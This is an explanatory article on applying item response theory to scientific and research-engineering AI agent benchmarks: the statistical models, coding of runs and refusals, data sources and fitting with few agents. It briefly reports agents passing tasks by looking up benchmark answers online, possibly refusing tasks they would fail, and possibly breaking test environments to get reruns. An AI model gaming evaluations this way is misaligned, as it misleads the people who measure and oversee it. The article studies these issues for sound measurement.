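# Item Response Theory and Adaptive Item Selection for Scientific-Task AI Benchmarks

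## Scientific-task benchmarks and how item response theory models them

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and test items on one numerical scale and give the probability that a particular test-taker succeeds on a particular item. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory for people sitting exams, and it still shapes large admissions tests such as the GRE and the SAT. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools, run code and keep a record of its work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each one. An item is any part of the benchmark that receives its own score, whether a question, a task, a subproblem or a single line of a grading rubric.

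### Question sets and agentic tasks

Some benchmarks of scientific ability are sets of questions with short answers, which a grader compares with a key. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a response passes if the chosen option matches the key. The questions were hard in 2023, but *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) now counts the set among the 13 of its 54 benchmarks on which the best models exceed 90%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 harder questions. Of these, 24% offer five or more options. The rest require an exact short answer, which a language model checks against the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

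Other benchmarks consist of agentic tasks, in which an agent works inside a computer environment, sometimes for hours, and is graded on what it produces there. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor et al., 2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 published papers that come with code and data. The agent answers questions about the output of a paper's code and passes only if every answer is right. At the hardest of three levels, it must first install and run the code itself. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao et al., 2024) tests the writing of research code. It divides 80 problems from mathematics and the natural sciences into 338 subproblems. The model writes a Python function for each subproblem and joins the functions together, and test cases check the outputs. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) has 102 data-analysis tasks drawn from 44 papers. The agent writes a complete Python program for each task, and a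 script runs it and applies a task-specific criterion, such as a minimum score for a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic.

Three further benchmarks test agents on AI research itself. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model marks each of 8,316 criteria as pass or fail, and the score for each paper is a weighted average of those marks. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The agent has up to 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions, and it succeeds if the submission would have won a medal against the human entrants. RE-Bench, as described in *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on frontier research-engineering tasks and compares their results with those of human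 experts.

Question sets and agentic benchmarks differ in ways that matter for IRT. A question set has hundreds or thousands of items, each cheap to run and mostly unrelated to the others, and a test-taker can sometimes guess the answer. An agentic benchmark has a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. Guessing rarely helps, but the parts of a task often build on each other, and runs cost more. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing to run 16 combinations of model and scaffold three times each on 6,627 tasks. Costs this high are a good reason to extract more information from each result than an average score uses.

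### What a plain average leaves out

Benchmarks usually score agents by pass rate, the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted. This weights every task equally, which is most clearly a problem when agents have attempted different tasks. Suppose agent A passes five of ten tasks that nearly every agent passes, and agent B passes five of ten that nearly every agent fails. Both have a pass rate of 50%, but B appears more capable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that the share of models that fail a task is similarly a poor measure of its difficulty. That share also depends on how capable the models were, so a task that only weak models attempted will look hard.

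Such gaps are common. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier results on nine agent benchmarks, three of them scientific. Only two of the nine had results for at least four of the study's models run with the same scaffold.

The usual remedy is to keep only the tasks that everyone completed. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 real user requests and ran nine models on them. Several models declined some requests on safety grounds, so the averages would have covered different tasks, and the team cut the set to the 178 requests that ran under all nine. This is sound practice for an average, but it throws away usable results from up to eight models for every task dropped. An IRT model can leave the missing cells of the results table empty and fit the rest, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) does with a table of agents by tasks.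 (The empty cells must not themselves be a sign of failure. If agents tend to refuse exactly the tasks they would have failed, leaving the cells blank flatters them.)

Two agents can attempt the same ten tasks and each pass a different five. Whether their equal averages indicate equal ability depends on which IRT model describes the tasks.

### The 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models

All three models start from the gap between an agent's ability and an item's difficulty. In the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model, the chance of success is

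P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where P is the probability that the agent passes the item, θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which an agent has an even chance. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. Only differences count in the formula, which leaves the zero of the scale to convention; analysts often put it at the average ability of the agents tested.

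The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) lets items differ in a second way:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty b. An item with a large a separates agents whose ability is just below b from those just above it. If a is near zero, strong and weak agents pass at almost the same rate, so the item provides little information about their ability.

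The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) adds a floor for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where c is the chance that a very weak test-taker passes anyway. On a multiple-choice question with four options, c should be about 0.25.

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, an agent at θ = 0 is one unit below the difficulty, so its chance of success is P = 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 1 / 5.48, or 0.18. The chance is 0.50 at θ = 1 and 0.82 at θ = 2. If the same item were a four-option question with c = 0.25, the three chances would rise to 0.39, 0.63 and 0.86. The chance at θ = b is therefore 50% only when the model ignores guessing.

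For most agentic tasks, the guessing parameter c can stay at zero. Siegel and colleagues gave every CORE-Bench task at least one question that an agent cannot guess, often one with an open-ended numeric answer. Phan and colleagues admitted a multiple-choice question to Humanity's Last Exam only if the language models they tried did worse on average than random guessing, so even a c of 0.2 for a five-option question is probably too high for agents about as strong as those models.

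In the example of agents A and B, suppose that A's ten tasks all have b = −1 and B's all have b = 1. Under the 1PL, passing half of their own tasks puts A at θ = −1 and B at θ = 1. The model predicts that B would pass 88% of A's tasks and A would pass 12% of B's.

If two agents attempt the same tasks and pass equally many, the 1PL gives them the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they passed. An agent that passed more of the hard tasks must also have failed more of the easier ones, and in the 1PL those failures lower its estimate exactly as much as the hard passes raise it. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, proves that if success depends only on the difference θ − b, the number of passes contains all the information about ability in the responses precisely when the 1PL holds. A plain average over a common set of tasks therefore loses no information about ability if all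 items discriminate equally, and anyone who reports only an average is implicitly assuming that they do.

Under the 2PL model, each pass counts in proportion to its item's discrimination, a. Suppose four items all have difficulty b = 0, two with a = 1.5 and two with a = 0.5. If one agent passes only the two items with a = 1.5 and another passes only the two with a = 0.5, both have a pass rate of 50%, but their best-fitting abilities are about 0.91 and −0.91, respectively.

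Researchers have long disagreed about whether to let discrimination vary between items. In the 1PL, the ratio of two agents' odds of success is the same on every item, because the item's difficulty cancels out. Comparisons between agents therefore do not depend on which items they were given, which is useful for benchmarks that change over time. Followers of Rasch believe a test needs this property to count as a measurement, and would discard items that do not fit. Their opponents answer that discarding these items loses information about which items separate test-takers well. This objection is reasonable for scientific tasks that take weeks to write, but an extra parameter for every item is hard to estimate with the small number of agents usually available. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* and *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* both use the 1PL, while *Item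 Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits a separate 2PL to each of its benchmarks.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* points out that a task's fitted difficulty reflects whatever makes agents fail it, including an over-strict grader or a task that cannot be done at all, and that fitted ability also reflects the quality of the scaffold. A high b can therefore result from a broken test case as well as from difficult physics. This warning applies to the benchmarks above, since *SciCode-Verified* (2026) found that defects in SciCode had made models look worse at scientific coding than they are.

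### Information and the standard error

Once a and b are in hand, it is possible to work out how much a response will narrow the estimate of an agent's ability before anyone pays for the run. The quantity is called Fisher information. It equals the squared slope of the success curve divided by the variance of the pass-or-fail result. The slope of the 2PL curve is a·p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success at the ability in question, and the variance is p(1 − p), so the information from one item is

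I(θ) = a² p(1 − p)

For the item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, this gives 2.25 × 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.34, at θ = 0 and 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56, at θ = 1. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE(θ) = 1 / √(total information)

For an agent at θ = 1, one such item gives an ability estimate with a standard error of 1.33, which is close to useless. Ten such items reduce the standard error to 0.42. The last column below shows how many copies of the item are needed to reach 0.3.

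| Ability θ | Chance of success | Information from one item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 110 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 110 |

An item is most informative when its outcome is most uncertain. A task with a 95% pass rate provides less than a fifth of the information it would provide at 50%, which is why people complain when a benchmark becomes saturated. For the same reason, a short test can be as informative as a long one if the difficulty of its tasks is close to the ability of the agent being tested.

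Discrimination enters the information formula squared, but raising it increases information only near the item's difficulty. Doubling a from 1.5 to 3 raises the information at θ = 1, the item's difficulty, from 0.56 to 2.25, but lowers it at θ = −1 from 0.10 to 0.02. A highly discriminating item is therefore nearly worthless outside a narrow range of ability. Guessing also reduces information, since a pass may be luck. With a = 1.5 and c = 0.25, the general definition gives 0.34 at θ = 1 instead of 0.56.

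The standard error formula also assumes that a and b are exact. But analysts estimate them from the results of agents already tested, often only a few dozen, so the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated standard error.

### The two assumptions

To estimate ability, IRT asks which value of θ makes the observed results most probable. The probability of the results, treated as a function of θ, is the likelihood. Suppose an agent passes an item with a = 1 and b = 0 and fails the familiar item with a = 1.5 and b = 1. If P₁ and P₂ are its chances of passing the two items, the likelihood is

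L(θ) = P₁(θ) × (1 − P₂(θ))

The likelihood is 0.50 × 0.82 = 0.41 at θ = 0 and 0.88 × 0.18 = 0.16 at θ = 2. It peaks near θ = 0.35, which is the ability estimate, with a standard error of about 1.2. A real benchmark has more responses, and each adds a factor to the product, P for a pass or 1 − P for a failure. This formula uses the theory's two main assumptions, that a single ability θ underlies all the responses and that the responses are independent of one another given θ.

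Unidimensionality is the assumption that one ability accounts for the pattern of successes across items, which is why the same θ appears in every factor. A benchmark might be half plotting tasks and half model-training tasks, all equally difficult and equally discriminating. One agent passes 80% of the plotting tasks and 20% of the training tasks, and another does the reverse. A single θ gives both agents the same ability and predicts that each will pass half the tasks of either type, so all four predictions miss by 30 percentage points. The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. If three quarters were plotting tasks, the first agent would lead by 65% to 35%. Several skills can still behave like one ability if they rise and fall together from one agent to the next, but whether they do so in scientific work is an empirical question.

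Local independence is the assumption that, among agents of equal ability, success on one item is independent of success on another. This assumption allows us to multiply the separate item probabilities to get the probability of a full set of results. Results can still be correlated across agents of different ability, because stronger agents are more likely to pass each item.

In SciCode's standard setup, for example, the model works on each subproblem using its own earlier code, and Tian and colleagues note that errors accumulate. In an extreme case, an agent would pass or fail three linked subproblems together, with a 50% chance of each outcome. The true probability of three passes is then 0.5, but the likelihood treats the subproblems as independent and gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It also counts one piece of evidence as three, so the total information is three times too large and the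 standard error is too small by a factor of √3, about 1.7, even though the ability estimate may look reasonable. SciCode also allows a setup in which the model receives the correct code for the earlier subproblems, which removes this source of dependence but makes the task less realistic.

Independence is probably the more fragile of the two assumptions for agentic work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) advocates IRT for AI benchmarks in general. It allows the underlying ability to differ between types of task, but warns that independence can be more of a problem for some benchmarks.

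### From human exams to AI agents

The founding work on item response theory (IRT) dates from the 1950s and 1960s. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the Rasch model in 1960, Frederic Lord worked independently on the same problem at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed the logistic models with discrimination and guessing. IRT became widely used only in the late 1970s and 1980s, when personal computers made it practical to fit the models. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) brought the method to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They fitted the item parameters to human responses, so a system's ability was measured on a human scale, whereas most later work calibrates items on the results of other AI systems. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), researchers used IRT in 2024 to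 estimate a model's ability from a small fixed subset of a benchmark, and in 2025 from subsets chosen adaptively, based on the model's answers so far. The work then extended to agent benchmarks. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 agent attempts under one common system, and in 2026 *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* used that project's leaderboard for the agentic part of a public set of difficulty estimates covering 25 benchmarks. IRT has spread unevenly because it requires data on which agent passed which task, and *Agent psychometrics* lists MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench among the major agent benchmarks without public task-level results.

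## Turning agent runs into a table of scores

The input to an IRT model is a response matrix, a table with one row per agent, one column per item and a score in each cell. In AIMS's *Data*, another chapter of the Stanford textbook, a cell may hold a 0 or 1, a number between 0 and 1, or nothing. An agent run produces much more than this, such as output files, a long transcript, and perhaps dozens of rubric marks or an error message. The analyst has to reduce all of it to one cell before fitting the model, and how they do so determines what the fitted abilities and difficulties mean.

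### What counts as an item

The same SciCode runs can fill 80 columns, one per problem, or 338, one per subproblem. PaperBench runs can fill 20 columns or 8,316. Scoring smaller items preserves information that is lost when only whole tasks are scored. An agent that solves four of five subproblems gets the same 0 on the whole problem as an agent that solves none, and on a hard benchmark many whole-task columns may contain only zeros.

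But subproblems of the same problem tend to pass or fail together, so 338 columns hold less information than 338 unrelated tasks would. Splitting tasks into smaller items also adds parameters to estimate. With nine agents, a 2PL model has to estimate each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from nine scores.

In some rubrics, a single rule can affect the marks for several criteria. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 laboratory science tasks, which a language model grades against expert-written rubrics. Its published example asks which of five explanations best fits the stability of a ruthenium-oxide catalyst, and awards up to 100 points. If the agent's own data check reports a failure and the agent picks an explanation anyway, it gets zero for the data check and at most 2 points for its conclusion. Because the same rule limits both marks, they can't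 sensibly be treated as separate items.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) has already used criteria as items for document retrieval, with documents in place of test-takers. However, it relies on criteria that many search queries share, whereas each PaperBench criterion belongs to one paper. With few agents, it is usually safer to give each task one column and record the points earned or subproblems solved as a graded score.

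### Models for counts and grades

A single pass-or-fail result can go straight into the 1PL or 2PL. If each agent attempts each task several times, the cell can hold the number of passes, and the binomial model applies:

P(Y = y) = C(n, y) · P^y · (1 − P)^(n − y)

Here n is the number of runs, y is the number of passes, C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y runs out of n, and P is the chance of success from the 1PL or 2PL. In theory, three runs provide three times the information of one.

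That is true only if ability and the item's parameters fully determine an agent's chance on the task. Suppose the model gives agents of some ability a 50% chance, but half of them can always do the task and half never can. Every agent then passes either zero or three runs out of three, although the binomial model gives each of those outcomes a probability of only 12.5%. The second and third runs add no information about general ability. More all-or-nothing counts than the binomial model predicts are the sign of this problem, and a reason to spend money on new tasks before repeating old ones.

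Ordered grades need a model with several thresholds per item. In the graded-response model, the chance of reaching grade k or higher is

P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

where b_k is the ability at which an agent has an even chance of grade k or better. The chance of exactly grade k is P(Y ≥ k) − P(Y ≥ k + 1). This suits a judge's overall rating of quality.

The partial-credit model compares neighbouring grades instead:

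P(Y = k) / P(Y = k − 1) = e^(θ − d_k)

where d_k is the ability at which grades k and k − 1 are equally likely. Because the chances of all grades must add up to 1, these ratios fix every one of them. The model extends the 1PL, so an agent's total points contain all the information about its ability. It fits counted credit, such as the number of SciCode subproblems solved within a problem.

Graded-response thresholds and partial-credit steps are not interchangeable. With a = 1 and graded-response thresholds at −1 and 1, an agent at θ = 0 gets the bottom, middle and top grades with probabilities 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. If −1 and 1 are used as partial-credit steps instead, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21.

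A long grading scale needs a lot of data, because a scale from 0 to 10 has ten thresholds to estimate for each item. In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues had three language models grade every run from 0 to 10, where 8 meant work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. About 20% of the marks fell below 5 and 48% below 8. Merging the scale into 0–4, 5–7 and 8–10 would leave two thresholds per item and a fair share of the marks in each grade.

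The analyst must also record which judge graded each run. The K-Bench judges ranked the models almost identically, but the strictest judge called 22% of runs fully successful and the most lenient 49%. If different judges grade different runs, the IRT model needs a severity term for each judge, subtracted from θ − b. Otherwise an agent will look weaker just because a strict judge graded it.

### Continuous scores and thresholds

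RE-Bench measures how far an agent improves a piece of research code. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting solution and 1 to a reference solution, and a very good agent can exceed 1. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, developed a model for scores between 0 and 1, so RE-Bench scores would need rescaling first. The expected score follows the 1PL curve, and the actual score varies around it in a normal distribution:

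μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))), variance = k · μ(1 − μ)

The constant k measures noise. At k = 1, a score is as noisy as a pass-or-fail result, and a smaller k means a more precise score. The information from one score is approximately μ(1 − μ) / k. The obvious alternative, a beta distribution, cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, which agent benchmarks often produce. Balkır and colleagues tested their model on tasks such as summarization and translation, so its fit to long agentic tasks is unproven.

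Failed runs will likely add many zeros to the table. If an agent's expected score is 0.9 and k = 0.1, the standard deviation of its score is 0.095, so a zero is more than nine standard deviations below the expected score and will lower the ability estimate. It's probably better to model whether the run produced a gradable result as pass or fail, and apply the continuous model only to the runs that did. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly combines binary responses with probabilities in a single fit.

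Many benchmarks avoid continuous models by using a threshold to convert each score to pass or fail. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) had agents attempt unsolved biomedical research questions and graded each answer on a checklist of five to eight criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 and earns full, half or no credit. An answer counts as solved if its weighted average is at least 0.5.

Suppose a checklist has six criteria with weights adding up to 12. Four agents earn 12, 6, 5.5 and 0 points, for scores of 1.00, 0.50, 0.46 and 0. After the cut, the first two count as having solved the question and the last two do not. The table no longer shows the large gap within each pair, and it records the middle two agents as a success and a failure although their scores differ only by half credit on one minor criterion.

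The continuous model gives the size of the loss. The table shows how many equally difficult tasks are needed for a standard error of 0.3, assuming k = 0.1 and a cutoff of 0.5.

| Agent's expected score | Information, full score | Information, after the cut | Tasks needed, full score | Tasks needed, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 7 | 44 |

For an agent near the cut, the loss is modest. An agent that expects 0.8 almost always passes, so its passes reveal little.

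Jeong regards the 0.5 cut as only a reporting convention, because the three strongest agents rank in the same order by mean score (0.39, 0.44 and 0.53). That argument is reasonable for a ranking based on hundreds of questions, but weaker for item difficulties, which are each based on a handful of cells. When Jeong repeated the runs that had defined the hardest questions, 46.5% of the borderline questions moved to the other side of the cut.

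Converting scores to pass or fail makes sense if the cutoff itself matters, as with a Kaggle medal, or if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. The analyst should still store the raw scores and refit the model with a different cutoff, since moving the cutoff shifts every item's estimated difficulty. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work with a pass mark of 85%, includes a check of this kind. For MLE-bench, AIMS offers four versions of the table, including one with raw contest scores and one that records whether the agent beat the median entrant.

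### Crashes, timeouts and refusals

Some runs end without a proper answer. Suppose agents of a certain ability solve a task in 70% of the runs that finish, but faults in the test machine crash a fifth of all runs. If the analyst codes the crashes as failures, the pass rate falls to 56%. Under the 1PL, θ − b drops from 0.85 to 0.24, so the fitted difficulty rises by 0.61 even though the science is no harder. A laboratory with more reliable machines would get a different difficulty for the same task. The crashes also limit even a perfect agent to an 80% pass rate, and because a 2PL curve has to rise to 100%, the fitted discrimination is likely to be lower.

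Dropping every interrupted run causes the opposite error. *EverydayBench* repeats attempts that time out until one run finishes cleanly, so its difficulty estimates reflect only runs that finish. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, timeouts account for most of the weakest agents' runs. In K-Bench, two of the nine models had more than half their runs cut short, and Brueckner and colleagues warn that dropping those runs would raise the scores of the weakest systems.

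The code should therefore depend on what caused the interruption. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimization, reruns attempts that end in infrastructure faults but scores timeouts and exhausted memory as the agent's failures. Its main table has 768 scored runs, and another 215 runs ended in failed calls to a model provider. *InfraBench* (2026) covers the case in which the agent itself breaks the test environment. It scores the damaged environment, and gives zero if nothing is left to check, so that an agent can't get a second attempt by breaking the environment.

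*SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, counts all crashes and missing results as failures. This rule is simple and hard to exploit, but any infrastructure faults then raise the estimated item difficulties. Retrying failed runs can correct for such faults, but retrying an agent's genuine failures turns its score into a best-of-several result. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) retries only infrastructure faults, records the reason for each retry, and reports results with and without the retries.

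A timed-out run need not score zero, either. *Benchmarks as Software* grades whatever the agent had produced when time ran out, and 11.8% of those runs pass. The same analysis discards about 27% of all trials as infrastructure errors. When losses are that high, the analyst should check what share of planned runs received a score (the coverage) for each agent and each task. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports scores for 2,062 of the 2,073 runs planned in its additional experiments, and the 11 missing runs are too few to matter much.

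Refusals are harder to code because the agent did not attempt the task. With refusals left blank, the fitted scores estimate what the agent can do when it cooperates, and with refusals scored as zero, they estimate how useful it is to someone who needs the task done. K-Bench instead dropped the refused requests, and Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore provides no information about requests near a vendor's safety limits. Recording refusals with a separate code allows both fits. If the ranking differs between them, a report should give both.

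### Empty cells and tasks that nobody solves

Other cells are empty because nobody ran the model on that task. AIMS gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding problems. Its table is 88.8% full because older models attempted only the earlier problems. Other gaps exist because a model was too expensive to run or its developer expected a poor result.

AIMS argues that all these patterns violate the assumption behind most methods of filling in missing data, that gaps are random given the observed data. But an IRT model can be fitted without filling in the gaps, and a gap explained by release date alone adds no information about the missing result beyond what θ and b already predict. However, methods that treat all agents as draws from a single population pull the ability estimates of sparsely tested agents towards the average, which makes old, weak models look better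 than they are. Gaps that exist because someone expected a failure are more serious, and no standard fit corrects for them.

According to a majority of the judges, 22 of the 178 tasks in K-Bench were not solved by any model. When every agent fails a task, the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty b increases, so the best-fitting b is infinite. A prior, an assumption about the plausible range of difficulties, makes the estimate finite, but the prior then largely determines it. Pass/fail results on such a task cannot distinguish the current agents, though a graded score may. If the task is solvable, it is still worth keeping in the file because a stronger agent may pass it later.

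Selecting tasks for their difficulty causes a related problem. The hardest part of OpenBioRQ consists of 423 questions that three models all failed, so these models score 0% on it by construction. Any fit to those questions should exclude these models' rows. The larger set of 657 questions also came from failures by these three models, in an earlier round of runs, so scores on it probably understate their ability relative to other agents.

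### Where item-level results exist

The largest collection is AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, with 270 benchmarks and 92.1 million responses. The table below shows some of the scientific and research-engineering data that AIMS lists there and in the textbook.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Agents | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchCodeBench | Filling in missing code from machine-learning papers | 31 | 212 | Pass or fail |
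| NatureBench | Matching the best known results on scientific machine-learning tasks | 23 | 181 | Match or no match |
| ResearchClawBench | Autonomous scientific research | 37 | 40 | Weighted rubric |
| OpenBioRQ | Unsolved biomedical questions | 11 | 657 | Checklist, cut at 0.5 |
| SciGym | Simulated biology experiments | 6 | 959 | Several measures per task |
| CORE-Bench | Reproducing published results | 15 | 270 | Pass or fail |
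| MLE-bench | Kaggle contests | 30 | 75 | Four versions |
| PaperBench | Replicating machine-learning papers | 9 | 20 | Rubric average |

Some benchmarks in the table have more than one item per task. SciGym has 959 items for 137 tasks, exactly seven times as many, which suggests one item for each of seven measures per task. NatureBench has 181 items for 90 tasks. Treating these items as separate tasks would count the same run more than once. *Agent psychometrics* listed MLE-bench and PaperBench as lacking public task-level results, but AIMS has a table for each. The PaperBench table has only one column per paper, so it can't support an analysis of the 8,316 criteria. AIMS's *ResearchCodeBench* entry distinguishes incorrect answers from unobserved ones, as an IRT fit requires, but gives the licence as unknown.

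A second source, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covers SciCode, ScienceAgentBench and the hardest level of CORE-Bench. It includes nine models from 2025, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Kapoor and colleagues released the full agent logs as well as the scores, so an analyst can find out why a run failed and recode it. Some agents passed by looking up a benchmark's answers online, which can be seen in the logs but not in the scores.

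Newer benchmarks are often less open. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold on the 98 SciWorkBench tasks, which should give 1,274 rubric scores. The averages range from 22 to 57 out of 100, a spread that would suit IRT well, but Zhang and colleagues published only averages by agent and by discipline, so outsiders cannot fit an IRT model. Brueckner and colleagues plan to release the K-Bench scores while keeping the users' requests private. The scores will cover nine agents, three judges and eight graded dimensions, but only one run per agent and task, so nobody will be able to separate an agent's ability from luck on a particular run.

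### The case for releasing item-level results

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item's content, the test conditions, the responses and the scores whenever law and ethics allow. Its main reason is that averages hide faults in a benchmark. One example is a set of 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animal fears which. The questions fell into three clusters that largely matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep", so the models' results partly reflected a preference for certain animals. The project behind the paper built OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models in a common format, to show that such releases are feasible.

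Published items can leak into training data, so the paper recommends held-out items, verified access and delayed release, and adds that developers can filter out items they know about. The responses already exist once an evaluation has run, so the extra work is in converting, checking and storing them, and shared tools reduce it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduced a standard file format for evaluation results, with converters from popular tools, but results for individual items are optional.

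Leaks are a bigger worry for agentic science tasks, which are few and expensive to replace. But an IRT model can be fitted without the text of the tasks, using a table with anonymous task labels, as in the K-Bench plan. The drawback is that analysts can't tell from such a table why a task's results are strange. The most useful version would have one row per run, giving the model, scaffold, task label, run number, raw score, judge, time limit and reason the run ended. Analysts could then make all their own choices about items, thresholds and crashes.

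## Fitting difficulty and discrimination when few agents have been tested

Fitting an IRT model to a response matrix means estimating an ability for every row and a difficulty, and perhaps a discrimination, for every column. The analyst first fixes the zero and the unit of the scale, then chooses between the 1PL and the 2PL, sets priors, runs an estimation program, checks that the program has converged, and tests the fitted model on results it has not seen. These steps need little computing. The 159 fits in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) took less than one hour of processor time in total.

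Fitting is hard because the public result tables for scientific benchmarks have only 6 to 37 agents, and usually more tasks than agents. Large human exams fit each item's parameters to responses from hundreds or thousands of people. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that a stable 2PL fit needs at least 200 test-takers, far more than any of these tables includes.

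### How much a few dozen agents reveal about a task

Fisher information works for tasks as well as for agents. Under the 1PL, each agent's result contributes p(1 − p) to the information about a task's difficulty, where p is that agent's chance of passing. The product never exceeds 0.25, so with 25 agents the standard error of a difficulty is at best

SE(b) = 1 / √(25 × 0.25) = 0.4

and that requires every agent to have an even chance on the task. Real agents differ in ability, and an agent with a 95% chance contributes only 0.05. The table below gives the best case and two more realistic figures. The realistic figures assume that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the analyst somehow knows them exactly.

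| Agents | SE of difficulty, best case | SE of difficulty, hard task (b = 2) | SE of discrimination (a = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

If two difficulties each have a standard error of 0.4, their difference has a standard error of 0.57, and the two tasks must be about 1.1 units apart before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. That is the gap between a task an agent passes half the time and one it passes a quarter of the time. With 25 agents, an analyst can therefore sort tasks into easy, medium and hard, but not much more finely. Discrimination estimates are even less precise. A task whose true discrimination is 1 gets a 95% interval from about 0 to 2. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, the analyst can't tell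 whether the task provides no information or four times as much as it really does.

With few agents, abilities can be estimated more precisely than task parameters because their precision depends mainly on the number of tasks. A hundred well-chosen tasks with a = 1 give an agent's ability a standard error of about 0.2, however few other agents there are, not counting error in the task difficulties. A small panel can therefore be enough for a rough ranking of agents even when it is too small to support statements about single tasks. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, the fitted abilities correlate with the plain weighted average at about 0.986. Agents close together in ability may still be impossible to separate. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) put error bars on abilities for a standard leaderboard of 12 models and found that only a small fraction of the pairs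 differed reliably.

More runs per agent are a poor substitute for more agents. Twelve models with 32 runs each give 384 results per task, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.10. But if each model is better or worse at a given task than its overall ability predicts, typically by about one unit of ability, the standard error can't fall much below 1/√12, or 0.29, however many runs there are.

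### The zero, the unit and the number of parameters

The 1PL leaves the zero of the scale to convention, so without further instructions a fitting program can keep shifting its estimates along the scale indefinitely. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* lists three remedies, any of which works: make the abilities (or the difficulties) sum to zero, fix one parameter at zero, or use priors centred on zero.

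The 2PL also does not fix the unit of the ability scale. Three agents with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 have the same chances of solving a task with b = 2 and a = 1 as three agents with abilities of −2, 0 and 2 have of solving a task with b = 4 and a = 0.5. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of abilities to 1.

Both conventions make the estimates depend on which agents were tested. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* calibrated its items on 102 models for one benchmark and 103 for the other. These panels are large for this field but narrow, since all the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. A task one unit above the average of such a panel might be trivial for a frontier agent. As Stanford AIMS Lab notes, difficulties estimated from one sample of models carry over to another only if the Rasch model fits the data, and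 even then the zero has to be aligned. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* adds that items must behave the same way in different groups of respondents. Anyone who publishes difficulties should also list the agents used to estimate them.

With 25 agents and 100 tasks, there are 2,500 results to fit either a 1PL model, which has 124 free parameters once the zero is fixed, or a 2PL model, which has 223. The 2PL has about 11 results per parameter on average, but each task's difficulty and discrimination must be estimated from only 25 passes and failures on that task.

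### When the strongest agents pass and the rest fail

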